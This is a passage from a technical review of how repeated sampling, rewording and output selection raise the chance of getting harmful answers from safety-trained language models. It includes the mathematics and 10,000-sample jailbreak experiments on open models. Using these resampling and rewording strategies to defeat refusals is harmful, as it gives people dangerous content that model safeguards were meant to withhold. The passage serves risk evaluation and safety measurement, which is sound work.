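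Errors in only the highest scores are enough to make selection less effective. Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the selector's score misleading only for the top 5%. With batches of about 50 or more outputs, a rule that sometimes passed over the top-scoring output gave results about 10% better than always choosing it. This happens because selection from large batches depends almost entirely on the highest-ranked outputs. In a batch of 64, the chosen output comes from the top 1% of the distribution about half the time.

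Whether selection eventually fails depends on how often very large errors occur, because an extreme score can come from either an excellent output or a huge error. If errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, huge errors are so rare that extreme scores remain good evidence of quality, and Gui and colleagues show that selection keeps improving. If errors have a power-law tail, an extreme score eventually becomes almost useless as evidence, and the chosen output is no better than average. If errors have an exponential tail, the quality of the chosen output levels off. But if errors are larger for bad outputs than for good ones, even normally distributed errors can make selection worse than a random pick, which fits the analysis by Yano and colleagues.

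Gui and colleagues also checked how common failure is in practice by testing 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, answers with scores in the top eighth were at least as good as average. The six exceptions all involved short programming problems. In one, accuracy peaked at two answers. In three others, choosing by score was worse than picking at random from the start, and by 32 answers accuracy was 8 to 17 percentage points lower. Choosing by score therefore seems to backfire rarely at the scale of an ordinary user's retries, but we can't tell from tests with 32 answers what happens at 10,000.

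The amount of data used to train the selector limits how much anyone can gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, 2026) trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by a large one. For each small model, they found which number of outputs n, up to 8,192, gave the highest true gain. This highest gain rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If every comparison is relevant to the user's query, their theoretical ceiling rises by less than 40% across that 500-fold increase in data.

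### How people who misuse models choose

None of these experiments involved misuse, but they suggest what to expect when people choose harmful outputs. People who choose by taste usually look at a few dozen outputs at most, so they mainly risk wasting effort. Broockman and colleagues found that amateurs and professionals barely beat chance at predicting which messages persuade. If that holds, r is close to zero and generating more messages adds almost nothing. A later section covers persuasion experiments that used a selector.

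Clicks come from real people, and a large audience reduces the noise. But clicks measure attention, and a false story may attract them by being so outrageous that few readers believe it. If click counts vary more among unbelievable stories than among believable ones, choosing the most-clicked story from a larger batch could produce a less believable one. This prediction comes from the tail-competition analysis, and these studies did not measure the effect.

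A scoring model takes little compute to run, so it allows the largest batches, where errors in the highest scores matter most. Reward models mostly learn from ordinary users' preferences, so their scores may not reliably predict whether a message will deceive someone, and high average accuracy wouldn't show that they do. In one simulation by Gui and colleagues, a selector that ranked pairs correctly 83% of the time still failed at large n.

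Poor choices by individual users don't necessarily protect an audience. Suppose 5,000 users choose so badly that they effectively post random outputs, and a platform promotes the top 1% by a measure that correlates 0.5 with true effect. The promoted posts will average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean on the platform's measure, and so 1.33 above it in true effect, which is more than a user with r = 0.5 gains by choosing from 20 outputs. Because the users post at random, the platform can still select from the full spread of outputs, although it may promote posts for reasons that have little to do with how convincing they are.

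### Tasks that come with a reliable check

Some actors can try outputs instead of predicting which will work. A person who asks for malicious code can run it, and a scammer can see whether a victim answers. For such tasks, the previous section's assumption of a perfect selector may be close to reality.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of success when a check makes errors. Suppose a share p of outputs is usable, the check accepts a usable output with probability t and an unusable one with probability f, and the user picks at random among the accepted outputs. The chance that a single output is both usable and accepted is a = tp. The chance that it is accepted at all is s = tp + f(1 − p). After n outputs, the chance of ending up with a usable one is

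(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

The first factor is the share of accepted outputs that are usable, which more attempts can't raise. The second is the chance that the check accepts at least one output, which approaches 1 as n grows. The first factor is therefore the upper limit of the product, and when usable outputs are rare, it depends heavily on how often the check accepts unusable ones. The table assumes that one output in 1,000 is usable and that the check accepts 90% of usable outputs.

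| Unusable outputs the check accepts | Highest possible chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% |

If the check never accepts an unusable output, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − tp)ⁿ, which is the earlier formula for repeated attempts with a slightly lower rate. The user then only needs more attempts to make up for good outputs that the check wrongly rejects. Evaluators' own judges also wrongly accept some outputs, which a later section on repeated-sampling experiments covers.

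Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, contrast proof checkers, which never accept a wrong proof, with the short test suites that programmers use, which often pass faulty code. Without a reliable check, users can often fail to find a good answer among the ones they have. Iyengar reports that when a small Llama model answered competition math problems many times, it produced at least one correct answer for 98% of the problems, but its most common answer was correct for only about 43%. Asking several AI judges doesn't necessarily help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On one set of math problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

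The number of attempts worth making also depends on how much harm a false acceptance does to the user. Stroebl and colleagues gave simulated users a reward for each correct program and a penalty for each faulty one that passed the tests. Even when generation was free, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it could be zero for weak models when the penalty was large. A criminal faces a similar tradeoff if a failed intrusion alerts the target, but a scammer loses almost nothing when a message gets no reply and can keep trying.

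A reply proves that a message worked once, but not that it works better than others. If a scammer sends each of 100 messages to 20 people and reuses the one with the most replies, that message will usually get a lower reply rate the next time, because its first result was partly luck (the winner's curse). If each message goes to thousands of people, the counts become reliable enough to choose well.

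Instructions for making a dangerous substance are hard to check, because a real test means following them, and each attempt may be slow, expensive and hazardous. A novice with 1,000 sets of instructions may have a usable one but no practical way to identify it. An expert can rule out many of the unusable sets by reading them and so gains more from the same outputs, but also needs the model less.

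## The mathematics of repeated attempts when requests differ in risk

When harm is yes-or-no, a user who can recognize a usable output needs only one. For a query with per-sample rate p, the chance of getting at least one in n attempts is given by the earlier formula:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 299. Each extra attempt multiplies the chance that every attempt has failed by 0.99, so that chance declines exponentially.

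The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p stays the same. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that this excludes users who revise a query in response to earlier failures. The assumption holds well when users simply repeat the same query. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analyzed five sessions in which a small Llama model attempted each of 500 math problems 256 times. The model's success rate on a given problem varied between sessions hardly more than sampling noise alone would produce.

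### Why the average rate doesn't fit the formula

An evaluation covers many queries, so its result is success at n attempts, which is the share of queries for which at least one of n sampled outputs is harmful. If an evaluator knows only the average per-sample rate, using it as p can give the wrong result. The table illustrates this with three datasets that all have an average rate of 1%.

| Dataset | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
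|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every query has a rate of 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| A tenth of queries have a rate of 10%, the rest zero | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| A hundredth of queries have a rate of 100%, the rest zero | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

At 100 attempts, the formula's estimate is correct for the first dataset but too high by a factor of 6 for the second and 63 for the third. In the second dataset, 10% of the queries can produce a harmful output, and nearly all of these have done so long before the hundredth attempt. Repeating the other 90% never produces one.

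By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex (upward-curving) function is at least the function's value at the average. If a query's success rate per attempt is p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is convex in p for two or more attempts. The average failure rate across queries is therefore at least the value of (1 − p)ⁿ at the average p, and the average success rate is at most one minus that value. With two attempts, the gap is exactly the variance of p across queries.

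Bay and Yearick use this argument to prove that the formula gives an upper bound, which success reaches only if every query has the same rate. Spreading the rates further apart without changing their average can only lower success. The average rate is a lower bound, because it is the success rate at one attempt and retrying can't reduce success. So an evaluator who knows only that the average is 1% can conclude only that success at 100 attempts is between 1% and 63%.

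The average can therefore overstate what retries achieve, and it can also hide the worst queries. In the third dataset, anyone who asks one of the bad queries gets a harmful answer on the first try. If those are the most dangerous queries, an average of 1% is badly misleading, even though retrying adds nothing.

Sampling each query twice would reveal the difference. The share of queries with two harmful outputs is the average of p², so among 10,000 queries an evaluator would expect about one such query in the first dataset, ten in the second and 100 in the third.

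Evaluators have a good reason to prefer new queries to repeated ones, because sampling each query once is an efficient way to measure the average rate. Bay and Yearick measure how much rates differ between queries by the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same query. This correlation equals the variance of the rates divided by m(1 − m), where m is their average. It is 0 in the first dataset, 0.09 in the second and 1 in the third. In data from two Llama models on two math benchmarks, it ranged from 0.41 to 0.61. At a correlation of 0.5, even 10,000 outputs from one query provide only about as much information about the average rate as two outputs from different queries.

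### Spreading attempts over queries or models

The formula works with the average rate if every attempt uses a new, randomly chosen query. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes this case in its analysis. Each attempt then has the same chance of success, because the user doesn't know in advance which kind of query it will be. Someone who tries 100 random queries from the third dataset has a 63% chance of at least one harmful output, while someone who picks one at random and repeats it 100 times has a 1% chance.

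If many users each ask something different, the average risk gives the correct chance that at least one of them gets a harmful answer, however unevenly the risk is distributed. It doesn't give the correct chance that a person will get the answer to one particular question. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether the harm depends on getting a specific answer or any harmful answer is enough.

Differences between attempts at the same query have the opposite effect. Suppose one model gives a harmful answer to a query 10% of the time and another does so 30% of the time. A user who tries each once succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37%, compared with 36% for two attempts at the average rate of 20%. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that, for a group of model variants with different success rates, the chance of at least one success is never lower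 than the formula gives for their average rate.

The benefit can be large. If one model always answers and the other never does, trying both always works, while two attempts at the average rate would work 75% of the time. But mixing models mainly helps users who don't know which one is more permissive, since a user who knew would do at least as well by using that model for both attempts (51% in the first example).

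### How exponential decline becomes a power law

Earlier work on repeated attempts, in mathematics and in safety testing, found that the negative logarithm of average success often shrinks as a power law in the number of attempts n, in proportion to n^(−b) for some positive b. When success is close to 100%, its negative logarithm almost equals the failure share, so the failure share follows the same power law.

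In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this puzzling because failure on any single query should fall exponentially as attempts increase, which is eventually much faster than any power law. In data on 128 math problems and 159 harmful requests, failure did fall exponentially on each one. Yet for all but one of the models, the average over the same queries followed a power law.

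The failure share falls slowly because the queries that still fail after many attempts are increasingly the hard ones. Suppose half of all queries have a one in ten chance of producing a harmful output on each attempt, a quarter have a one in 100 chance, an eighth have a one in 1,000 chance, and so on. After 100 attempts, practically every query in the first group has produced a harmful output, so almost all the remaining failures come from the later groups. Making ten times as many attempts eliminates the next group, which is about half of what remains. The failure share is 65% after 10 attempts, 33% after 100, 16% after 1,000 and 8% after 10,000. This halving with every tenfold increase is a power law with b ≈ 0.30, although each group declines exponentially. If every query had this dataset's average rate of 5.3%, the failure share after 100 attempts would be only 0.4%.

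Schaeffer and colleagues prove two theorems that make this precise. Let f(p) be the density of per-sample rates across queries, so that f is high where many queries have similar rates. The first theorem says that a power law in f near zero is enough to produce a power law in average success. If f(p) is C × p^(b−1) plus smaller terms as p approaches zero, with C and b positive, then for large n

−log(success at n attempts) ≈ C × Γ(b) × n^(−b)

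Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The theorem holds because (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np) when p is small and close to zero otherwise, so the failure share is approximately the integral of C × p^(b−1) × e^(−np). Substituting u = np turns this into C × n^(−b) times the integral that defines Γ(b). For example, if rates are evenly spread between 0 and 1, then f(p) = 1, so C and b are both 1. The theorem then gives 1/n, while the exact failure share is 1/(n + 1).

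The second theorem is the converse. If average success follows a power law,

−log(success at n attempts) ≈ A × n^(−b)

then the density near zero must be

f(p) ≈ (A/Γ(b)) × p^(b−1)

So a power law in average success is evidence about the hardest queries, including ones whose rates are too low to measure individually.

The second theorem assumes that no group of queries has a rate of exactly zero and that f is continuous at and near zero. The continuity condition rules out any b below 1, because f then grows without limit as p approaches zero. All the exponents that Schaeffer and colleagues list for real models are below 0.5, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover them. The gap is more in the wording than in the idea, because a standard result, Karamata's Tauberian theorem, gives the matching conclusion about the share of queries with rates below a small value x without requiring continuity.

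The fitted exponents range from 0.19 to 0.49. Bay and Yearick point out that under a power law with exponent b, halving the failure share takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is about 4 times as many for the highest of these exponents and 36 times as many for the lowest. On a single query, by contrast, halving the chance that every attempt fails takes a fixed number of extra attempts (69 if each attempt has a 1% chance of success).

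*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a simplified linear model that can be solved exactly. Once the model has learned well enough, the exponent depends only on how many very hard cases there are. But the average rate depends mostly on the easy queries, so the two can vary almost independently.

### Where the power law stops

The exception in the data was Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model whose failure share fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that every harmful request succeeded against it within the sampling budget of up to 10,000 attempts. Its success rates therefore had no tail of very low values to slow the fall in the failure share. They show that if rates are evenly spread between a positive minimum a and a higher value, the failure share eventually falls roughly as (1 − a)ⁿ/n, which is close to exponential.

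For any model, failure on a finite list of queries must eventually decline exponentially if every query's success rate is above zero. This happens once n is much larger than 1 divided by the lowest success rate, because only the hardest query still matters. The power law therefore describes a limited range of n, though that range may cover every number of attempts that matters in practice.

Kazdan and colleagues warn that power laws typically hold only for large n and may not hold at all for some datasets. If the failure share is the sum of two power laws, the faster one can dominate at first and the slower one later. A curve that looks straight on a logarithmic plot over the first 100 attempts may therefore have the wrong slope for the next 10,000.

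If a share π of queries have a rate of exactly zero, success levels off at 1 − π no matter how many attempts are made, as it does at 10% and 1% in the second and third datasets above. Sampling can't establish that a rate is zero. A query that yields no harmful output in 10,000 attempts could still have a rate of up to about 0.03% (at 95% confidence), or about 300 harmful outputs in a million attempts.

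It is also unclear how much of the power law comes from the models and how much from the tests. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmark designers deliberately choose problems that vary in difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results that show a neat pattern. Real users would ask a different mix of queries, and the theorems don't imply that this mix would produce the same exponent, or a power law at all.

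### The Beta-mixture law

An evaluator could try to avoid using an average rate by estimating a separate rate for each query, putting each estimate into the formula and averaging the results. Schaeffer and colleagues note that this is biased. The chance of success is a concave function of p, so by Jensen's inequality, random error in the estimated rates makes the result too low on average, whereas using one average rate for all queries makes it too high. For example, suppose a query's true rate is 1% and the evaluator samples ten outputs. There is a 90% chance that none of them is harmful, in which case the estimated rate is zero and so is the predicted chance of success at any number of attempts. In the other 10% of cases, the predicted chance of success in 100 attempts is almost 100%. The average prediction is therefore about 10%, while the true figure is 63%.

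Feng and colleagues instead model the whole distribution of rates, in a method they call SABER. They assume that the rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose density is

f(p) = p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

The constant B(α, β) makes the total probability equal to 1. The parameters α and β control the shape near 0 and near 1, respectively. The average rate is α/(α + β).

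The failure share after n attempts is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)ⁿ only changes the exponent β − 1 into β + n − 1, so the integral is another Beta constant:

failure share = B(α, β + n) / B(α, β) = Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + n) / (Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + n))

For large n, the ratio Γ(β + n)/Γ(α + β + n) approaches n^(−α), which gives the scaling law:

success at n attempts ≈ 1 − (Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)) × n^(−α)

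The first theorem of Schaeffer and colleagues gives an exponent of α because the Beta density behaves like p^(α−1) near zero. Failures therefore disappear faster when α is larger. Feng and colleagues reverse this in one sentence, where they write that risk grows rapidly when α is small.

Progress slows because the queries that are still failing are mostly those with low success rates, even though each query's rate stays the same. Among queries that have already failed j times, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is α/(α + β + j). With α = 0.4 and β = 4, this chance is 9.1% on the first attempt, 2.8% after ten failures and 0.4% after 100.

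The table uses the same α and β to compare success under the Beta distribution with the result of putting the average rate of 9.1% into the simple formula.

| Attempts | Beta distribution | Formula with the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | practically 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | practically 100% |

For 1,000 attempts, the constant Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is 1.69 and 1,000^(−0.4) is 0.063, so the share of queries that fail on every attempt is about 0.107. An evaluation that sampled each query once would report a success rate of 9%, far below the 89% that persistent users could reach. Correcting for retries with the simple formula would give a failure share of practically zero, when about one in nine queries still fails.

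About 12% of the queries in this distribution have rates below one in 1,000. They contribute only 0.04% of the average rate but account for 88% of the failures that remain after 1,000 attempts. An evaluator could therefore measure the average precisely and still know almost nothing about these queries.

Feng and colleagues also allow for a fraction π of queries that never succeed, by multiplying the whole expression by 1 − π. If a fifth of queries never succeeded and the rest followed the distribution above, success at 1,000 attempts would be 71% instead of 89%, and no number of attempts could raise it above 80%.

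Beta distributions fitted to 12 test setups, each combining a model, a judge and a way of putting requests to the model, imply correlations of 0.06 to 0.63 between attempts at the same query. At the top of that range, harmful requests differ in risk about as much as the math problems differed in difficulty, and at the bottom they differ much less.

The ranking of setups by average rate did not always hold for repeated attempts. In two setups with the same model and judge, the fitted average rates were 27% and 15%, but the second setup overtook the first within 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, measured success was 75% in the first setup and 93% in the second. The fitted values of α, 0.16 for the first and 0.37 for the second, account for the reversal. The first setup had more queries that succeeded almost every time, which raised its average, but also more that almost never did. Ranking these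 setups by average rate would have correctly identified the riskier one for users who try only once, but not for persistent users.

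## Experiments that sample models thousands of times

Researchers have to send each query to the model many times to find those that produce a harmful output only once in several thousand attempts.

Some tests already reported more than an average in 2020. That year, Samuel Gehman and colleagues published RealToxicityPrompts, in which models continued each of many sentence openings 25 times. They recorded the highest toxicity score for each opening and averaged these maxima. This "expected maximum toxicity" is the average score a user would get by sampling 25 outputs per opening and keeping the most toxic one, and it can be far above the mean of all outputs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that models with a mean toxicity of about 0.3 still produced some highly toxic outputs.

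Programming tests have a similar measure, pass-at-k, which is the share of problems for which at least one of k generated programs works. With harmful outputs in place of working programs, this is success at n attempts. An evaluator who samples n outputs from a query and finds c harmful ones can estimate the chance of success at any smaller number of attempts k as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from n. If five outputs in 10,000 are harmful, a user who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 41% chance of getting at least one. A single large sample therefore provides the whole curve, from one attempt to 10,000.

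### Ten thousand answers to each query

Angell and colleagues sampled five open models 10,000 times on each of 313 harmful queries, producing about 15.7 million outputs. The queries came from the StrongREJECT benchmark and asked for harmful help in plain words. The developers of all five models had trained them to refuse such requests. The sampling temperature, which controls randomness, was 1.0, so each model drew its words from its own unadjusted probabilities. For comparison, Angell and colleagues also took one "greedy" answer per query, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. A small model trained for StrongREJECT judged the outputs, using the 0.75 cut-off described earlier.

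| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful output in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The greedy figures are based on very few flagged queries, since 1.6% of 313 is five and 0.3% is one. For Olmo-3-7B, the judge flagged one query with greedy decoding and 56 after 10,000 samples.

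A smaller test suggests that the switch from greedy to random answers didn't contribute to the rise. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) sent 100 unaltered harmful queries to four models up to 1,000 times each, using the same judge with a slightly lower cut-off. Two of the models were versions that other researchers had trained further to resist misuse. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge flagged 16% of greedy answers and 12% of single random ones. The table shows their results at temperature 1.0.

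| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 31% | 56% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7% | 16% | 35% | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B, hardened | 1% | 3% | 3% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B, hardened | 1% | 2% | 5% | 9% |

(The paper's main text gives 65% instead of 71% for Llama 3.1 8B at 1,000 attempts.)

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) argues that a moderate number of samples is often enough, because much of the rise in observed harm comes early. Each extra output adds less than the one before, but for Llama 3.1 8B, every tenfold increase in attempts still added 15 to 25 percentage points. For the hardened Llama 3, most of the rise came after the hundredth attempt, so evaluators need more samples to see how safer models fail.

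### Rankings that depend on the number of attempts

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers equally often under greedy decoding. With a few samples per query, Llama gave harmful outputs to fewer queries than Qwen, but the order reversed after 1,000 samples, and by 10,000 Llama's rate was ten points higher. An evaluator who stopped at 100 samples would have wrongly judged Llama safer for persistent users.

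The two test setups in which Feng and colleagues saw the order reverse within 15 attempts both used a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show that success over many attempts can change while the average hardly moves. They sent 100 harmful queries to two Llama 2 models and took 49 answers per query under each of 49 sampling settings. The average success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% under nearly all the settings, but the share of queries with at least one flagged answer among the 49 rose as the settings made answers more varied. Many queries became less likely to succeed on a given attempt, while the rate for others rose slightly from practically zero. As the previous section explained, spreading the same average risk over more queries raises success over many attempts.

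Researchers sometimes compare success rates measured with different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one method succeeded on 89% of queries and another on 31%. The first method had 392 attempts per query, while the second had one. If each attempt had only a 1% chance of producing a harmful output, 392 attempts would produce at least one 98% of the time, so the gap doesn't show that the first method was better.

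### Changing the wording

Users phrase the same request in different ways. Angell and colleagues therefore had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewordings of each query, without asking it to make them harder to refuse. It declined to reword four queries about biological risks, out of 313 in total. The researchers then used importance sampling to estimate the rate of harmful outputs for each wording. The next section explains this method, which measures rare events from fewer outputs.

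Harmless-looking changes in wording shifted the rates by several orders of magnitude. For one query about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated rate rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate for the same query rose from about one in eight million to 28%.

The highest of 25 noisy estimates is likely to be too high, an effect called the winner's curse. To check for this, the researchers took 100 queries and drew 100 outputs directly from the model for the original wording and for the rewording with the highest estimate.

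| Model | Queries with a harmful output, original wording | Worst rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

So the differences are too large to be selection noise. But the rewordings aren't always exact equivalents. At least one published example drops half of the original request.

A user wouldn't know in advance which wording was worst, but 100 attempts with each of the 25 wordings would take only 2,500 outputs and succeed at least as often as the right-hand column shows. For Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B, that rate is about the same as for 10,000 repeats of the original wording, given a margin of roughly ten points on a sample of 100 queries. A large population of users would try many wordings without anyone planning it.

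An evaluator therefore learns little about a request from the rate measured for one wording of it. The effect of wording doesn't bias an average over many queries, though, as long as the test queries are worded the way users word theirs.

### How many flagged outputs are really harmful

The main objection to all these results is that judges sometimes flag harmless outputs, and sampling more outputs gives them more chances to do so. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000 will flag about 63% of safe queries at least once in 10,000 samples. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, similarly calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs would flag 39.5% of safe queries within 50 attempts. Angell and colleagues do not report checking flagged outputs by hand. They say only that such judges are fallible and could introduce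 error.

The results themselves limit how often the judge could have wrongly flagged harmless outputs, assuming it did so at the same rate for every query and model. At a rate of one in 10,000, it would have flagged at least 63% of queries for each of the five models, but it flagged only 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Even if all of those flags were wrong, the error rate would be only about one in 50,000. At that rate, Llama-3.1-8B would still have produced a truly harmful output for about 68% of the queries.

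But judges' errors vary between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of each of two systems' outputs are harmful, and a judge correctly classifies 80% of the outputs from each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, it reports a rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. A judge that misclassifies outputs in Llama's style more often than those in Olmo's could therefore inflate Llama's figure, and could even produce the reversal between Llama and Qwen.

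Judges wrongly flag ordinary refusals less often than their published error rates would suggest. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, reports that a model judge flagged 43 of 314 outputs that people had labeled safe, or 14%. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with human labels on 596 outputs, and its figures imply that a classifier trained for the task wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. If those rates applied to ordinary refusals, a judge would flag at least one output for nearly every query within 50 attempts, which the Olmo result rules out. The test sets contained many borderline outputs, whereas a safety-trained model responds to plain harmful queries mostly with obvious refusals.

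A more useful number is the share of flagged outputs that people confirm as harmful. Two studies measured it for the StrongREJECT judge. Beyer and colleagues had two people label 400 flagged outputs, including some from altered queries. The labelers confirmed 59% of the flagged greedy answers. They confirmed only slightly fewer, 54%, in runs where the judge had flagged just one of many outputs, which are the cases most at risk of error. The study doesn't break this result down by length of run, so it doesn't show how reliable a single flag among 10,000 outputs would be.

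Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected human labels for 6,642 flagged outputs. People labelled only 1,437 (22%) as harmful and the other 5,205 as harmless. (The paper swaps the two percentages, but it also says that the number of outputs fell as the harm level rose, which fits the counts.) The standard for confirming harm was lenient, because partial compliance counted even if the information was wrong. The sample included test conditions with up to 10,000 attempts per query, which give a judge many chances to err.

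Applying these shares to the 10,000-sample results gives a rough idea of the damage.

| Model | Queries flagged | If 54% are real | If 22% are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.0% | 40% | 16% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 17.9% | 10% | 4% |

Even the lowest figure for Llama is ten times its greedy rate of 1.6%. The correction treats each query as if it had only one flag, so it discounts queries with many flags too heavily. But neither share was measured on these queries, and for Olmo in particular we can't rule out that most of the flags are wrong.

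The best evidence that repetition finds real harm comes from Nguyen and colleagues, because someone read the outputs. They sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each. In their single-answer test, none of the requests had produced a flagged output. After 100 answers, the result depended heavily on the judge:

| Judge | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 100 |
|---|---|
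| A rule that counts any answer without a refusal phrase | 100% |
| A trained classifier | 80% |
| A general model using StrongREJECT's written criteria | 50% |
| Reading by hand | about 42% |

The rule counted incoherent text as harmful. The hand check was informal and relied on personal judgment, but even 42% is a large rise from zero.

### Where judge errors matter most

As with users' own checks, wrong flags matter most when harmful outputs are rare. If a judge catches every harmful output and wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless ones, about 99% of its flags are right for a query with a true rate of one in 1,000. At a true rate of one in a million, only about 9% are right. A judge that is accurate enough for an average-case evaluation can therefore be too inaccurate to measure the tail.

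A judge's random misses matter little at large n because extra attempts make up for them, just as they do for a user whose check rejects good outputs. Gao also tested three general-purpose models as judges, and they missed between 35% and 94% of harmful outputs. If the worst of them, which caught 6%, judged a query with a true rate of 1%, the measured rate for single outputs would be 0.06%. But the judge would still flag at least one output in 10,000 attempts more than 99% of the time. More samples don't help, however, if a judge always misses one type of harm.

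Adding more judges is a weak remedy. Schwinn and colleagues tested four other judges on a balanced set of the flagged outputs, and their accuracy was close to chance. That result overstates how bad judges are in general, because the first judge had already wrongly flagged every harmless output in the set. But it does show how well a second judge can correct the first one's flags, and it suggests that safety judges share mistakes, as the judges of math answers did. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that model judges generally agreed little about operational misuse and much more about violence and extremism.

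Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged outputs for a query before counting it as a success. If 22% of flags are correct and errors are independent, there is a more than 90% chance that at least one of ten flags is correct. Independence is doubtful, though, because they also found that judges did much worse on some requests than on others. If something about a request misleads the judge, all ten flags may be wrong.

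Reading the flagged outputs is more reliable, and it takes less work than proving that a judge is accurate enough. To keep wrong flags below 5% of safe queries at 10,000 samples per query, a judge can wrongly flag at most about one harmless output in 200,000. To establish that, people would have to label nearly 600,000 harmless outputs and find that the judge had wrongly flagged none of them. For Olmo-3-7B, a person would learn more by reading one flagged output for each of the 56 queries.

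Judge errors also weaken the evidence for the reversal in GPT-4.1-mini. Schwinn and colleagues separately examined the type of setup that overtook the other there. In one of their comparisons, that type had the highest success rate before they corrected for wrong flags and the lowest afterwards. Feng and colleagues used a different judge, so this doesn't show that their reversal was an error, but ruling that out would require checking the flagged outputs by hand.

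### What small open models can and cannot show

The five models in the 10,000-sample test have between about 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, and they answer without a separate reasoning stage. They are good evidence that a model can refuse a query on the first try and still have a rate above zero, but poor evidence of how high that rate is in current frontier systems. Their results already range from 17.9% of queries to 99.5%, and Olmo-3-7B, the newest of the five, has the lowest figure. The hardened models that Beyer and colleagues tested also show that training can keep success low over 1,000 attempts.

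None of these studies repeats the 10,000-sample test on a frontier model. The closest is the work on GPT-4.1-mini, which made up to 1,000 attempts but did not simply repeat unaltered queries. Developers have published some figures for many attempts, which a later section covers.

A lower rate wouldn't necessarily mean less harm, because a frontier model's rare harmful answer could be far more useful than a small model's. Frontier systems also have protections outside the model, including output filters and account suspensions. Schwinn and colleagues left commercial models out of their study partly because harmful queries frequently led to suspensions, which made large-scale testing impractical. Suspensions also hinder a person who wants to make 10,000 attempts from one account, but they are much less effective against 10,000 people who make one attempt each.

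## Forecasting large-scale risk from small tests

Even 10,000 samples per query are few compared with the billions of requests that popular models receive each day. Evaluators therefore need ways to estimate rates of harmful outputs that are too low to show up in any test they can practically run.

The simplest approach is to count. Suppose an evaluator samples n independent outputs and finds no harmful ones. If the per-sample rate is p, a clean result like this has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the test leaves open at 95% confidence:

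p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a test of n outputs finds no harmful ones, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of harmful outputs is about 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A test that finds no harmful outputs among 1,000 is therefore compatible with a rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 harmful outputs in a million. To rule out rates above one in a million at the same confidence level, an evaluator needs about three million outputs with no harmful ones among them.

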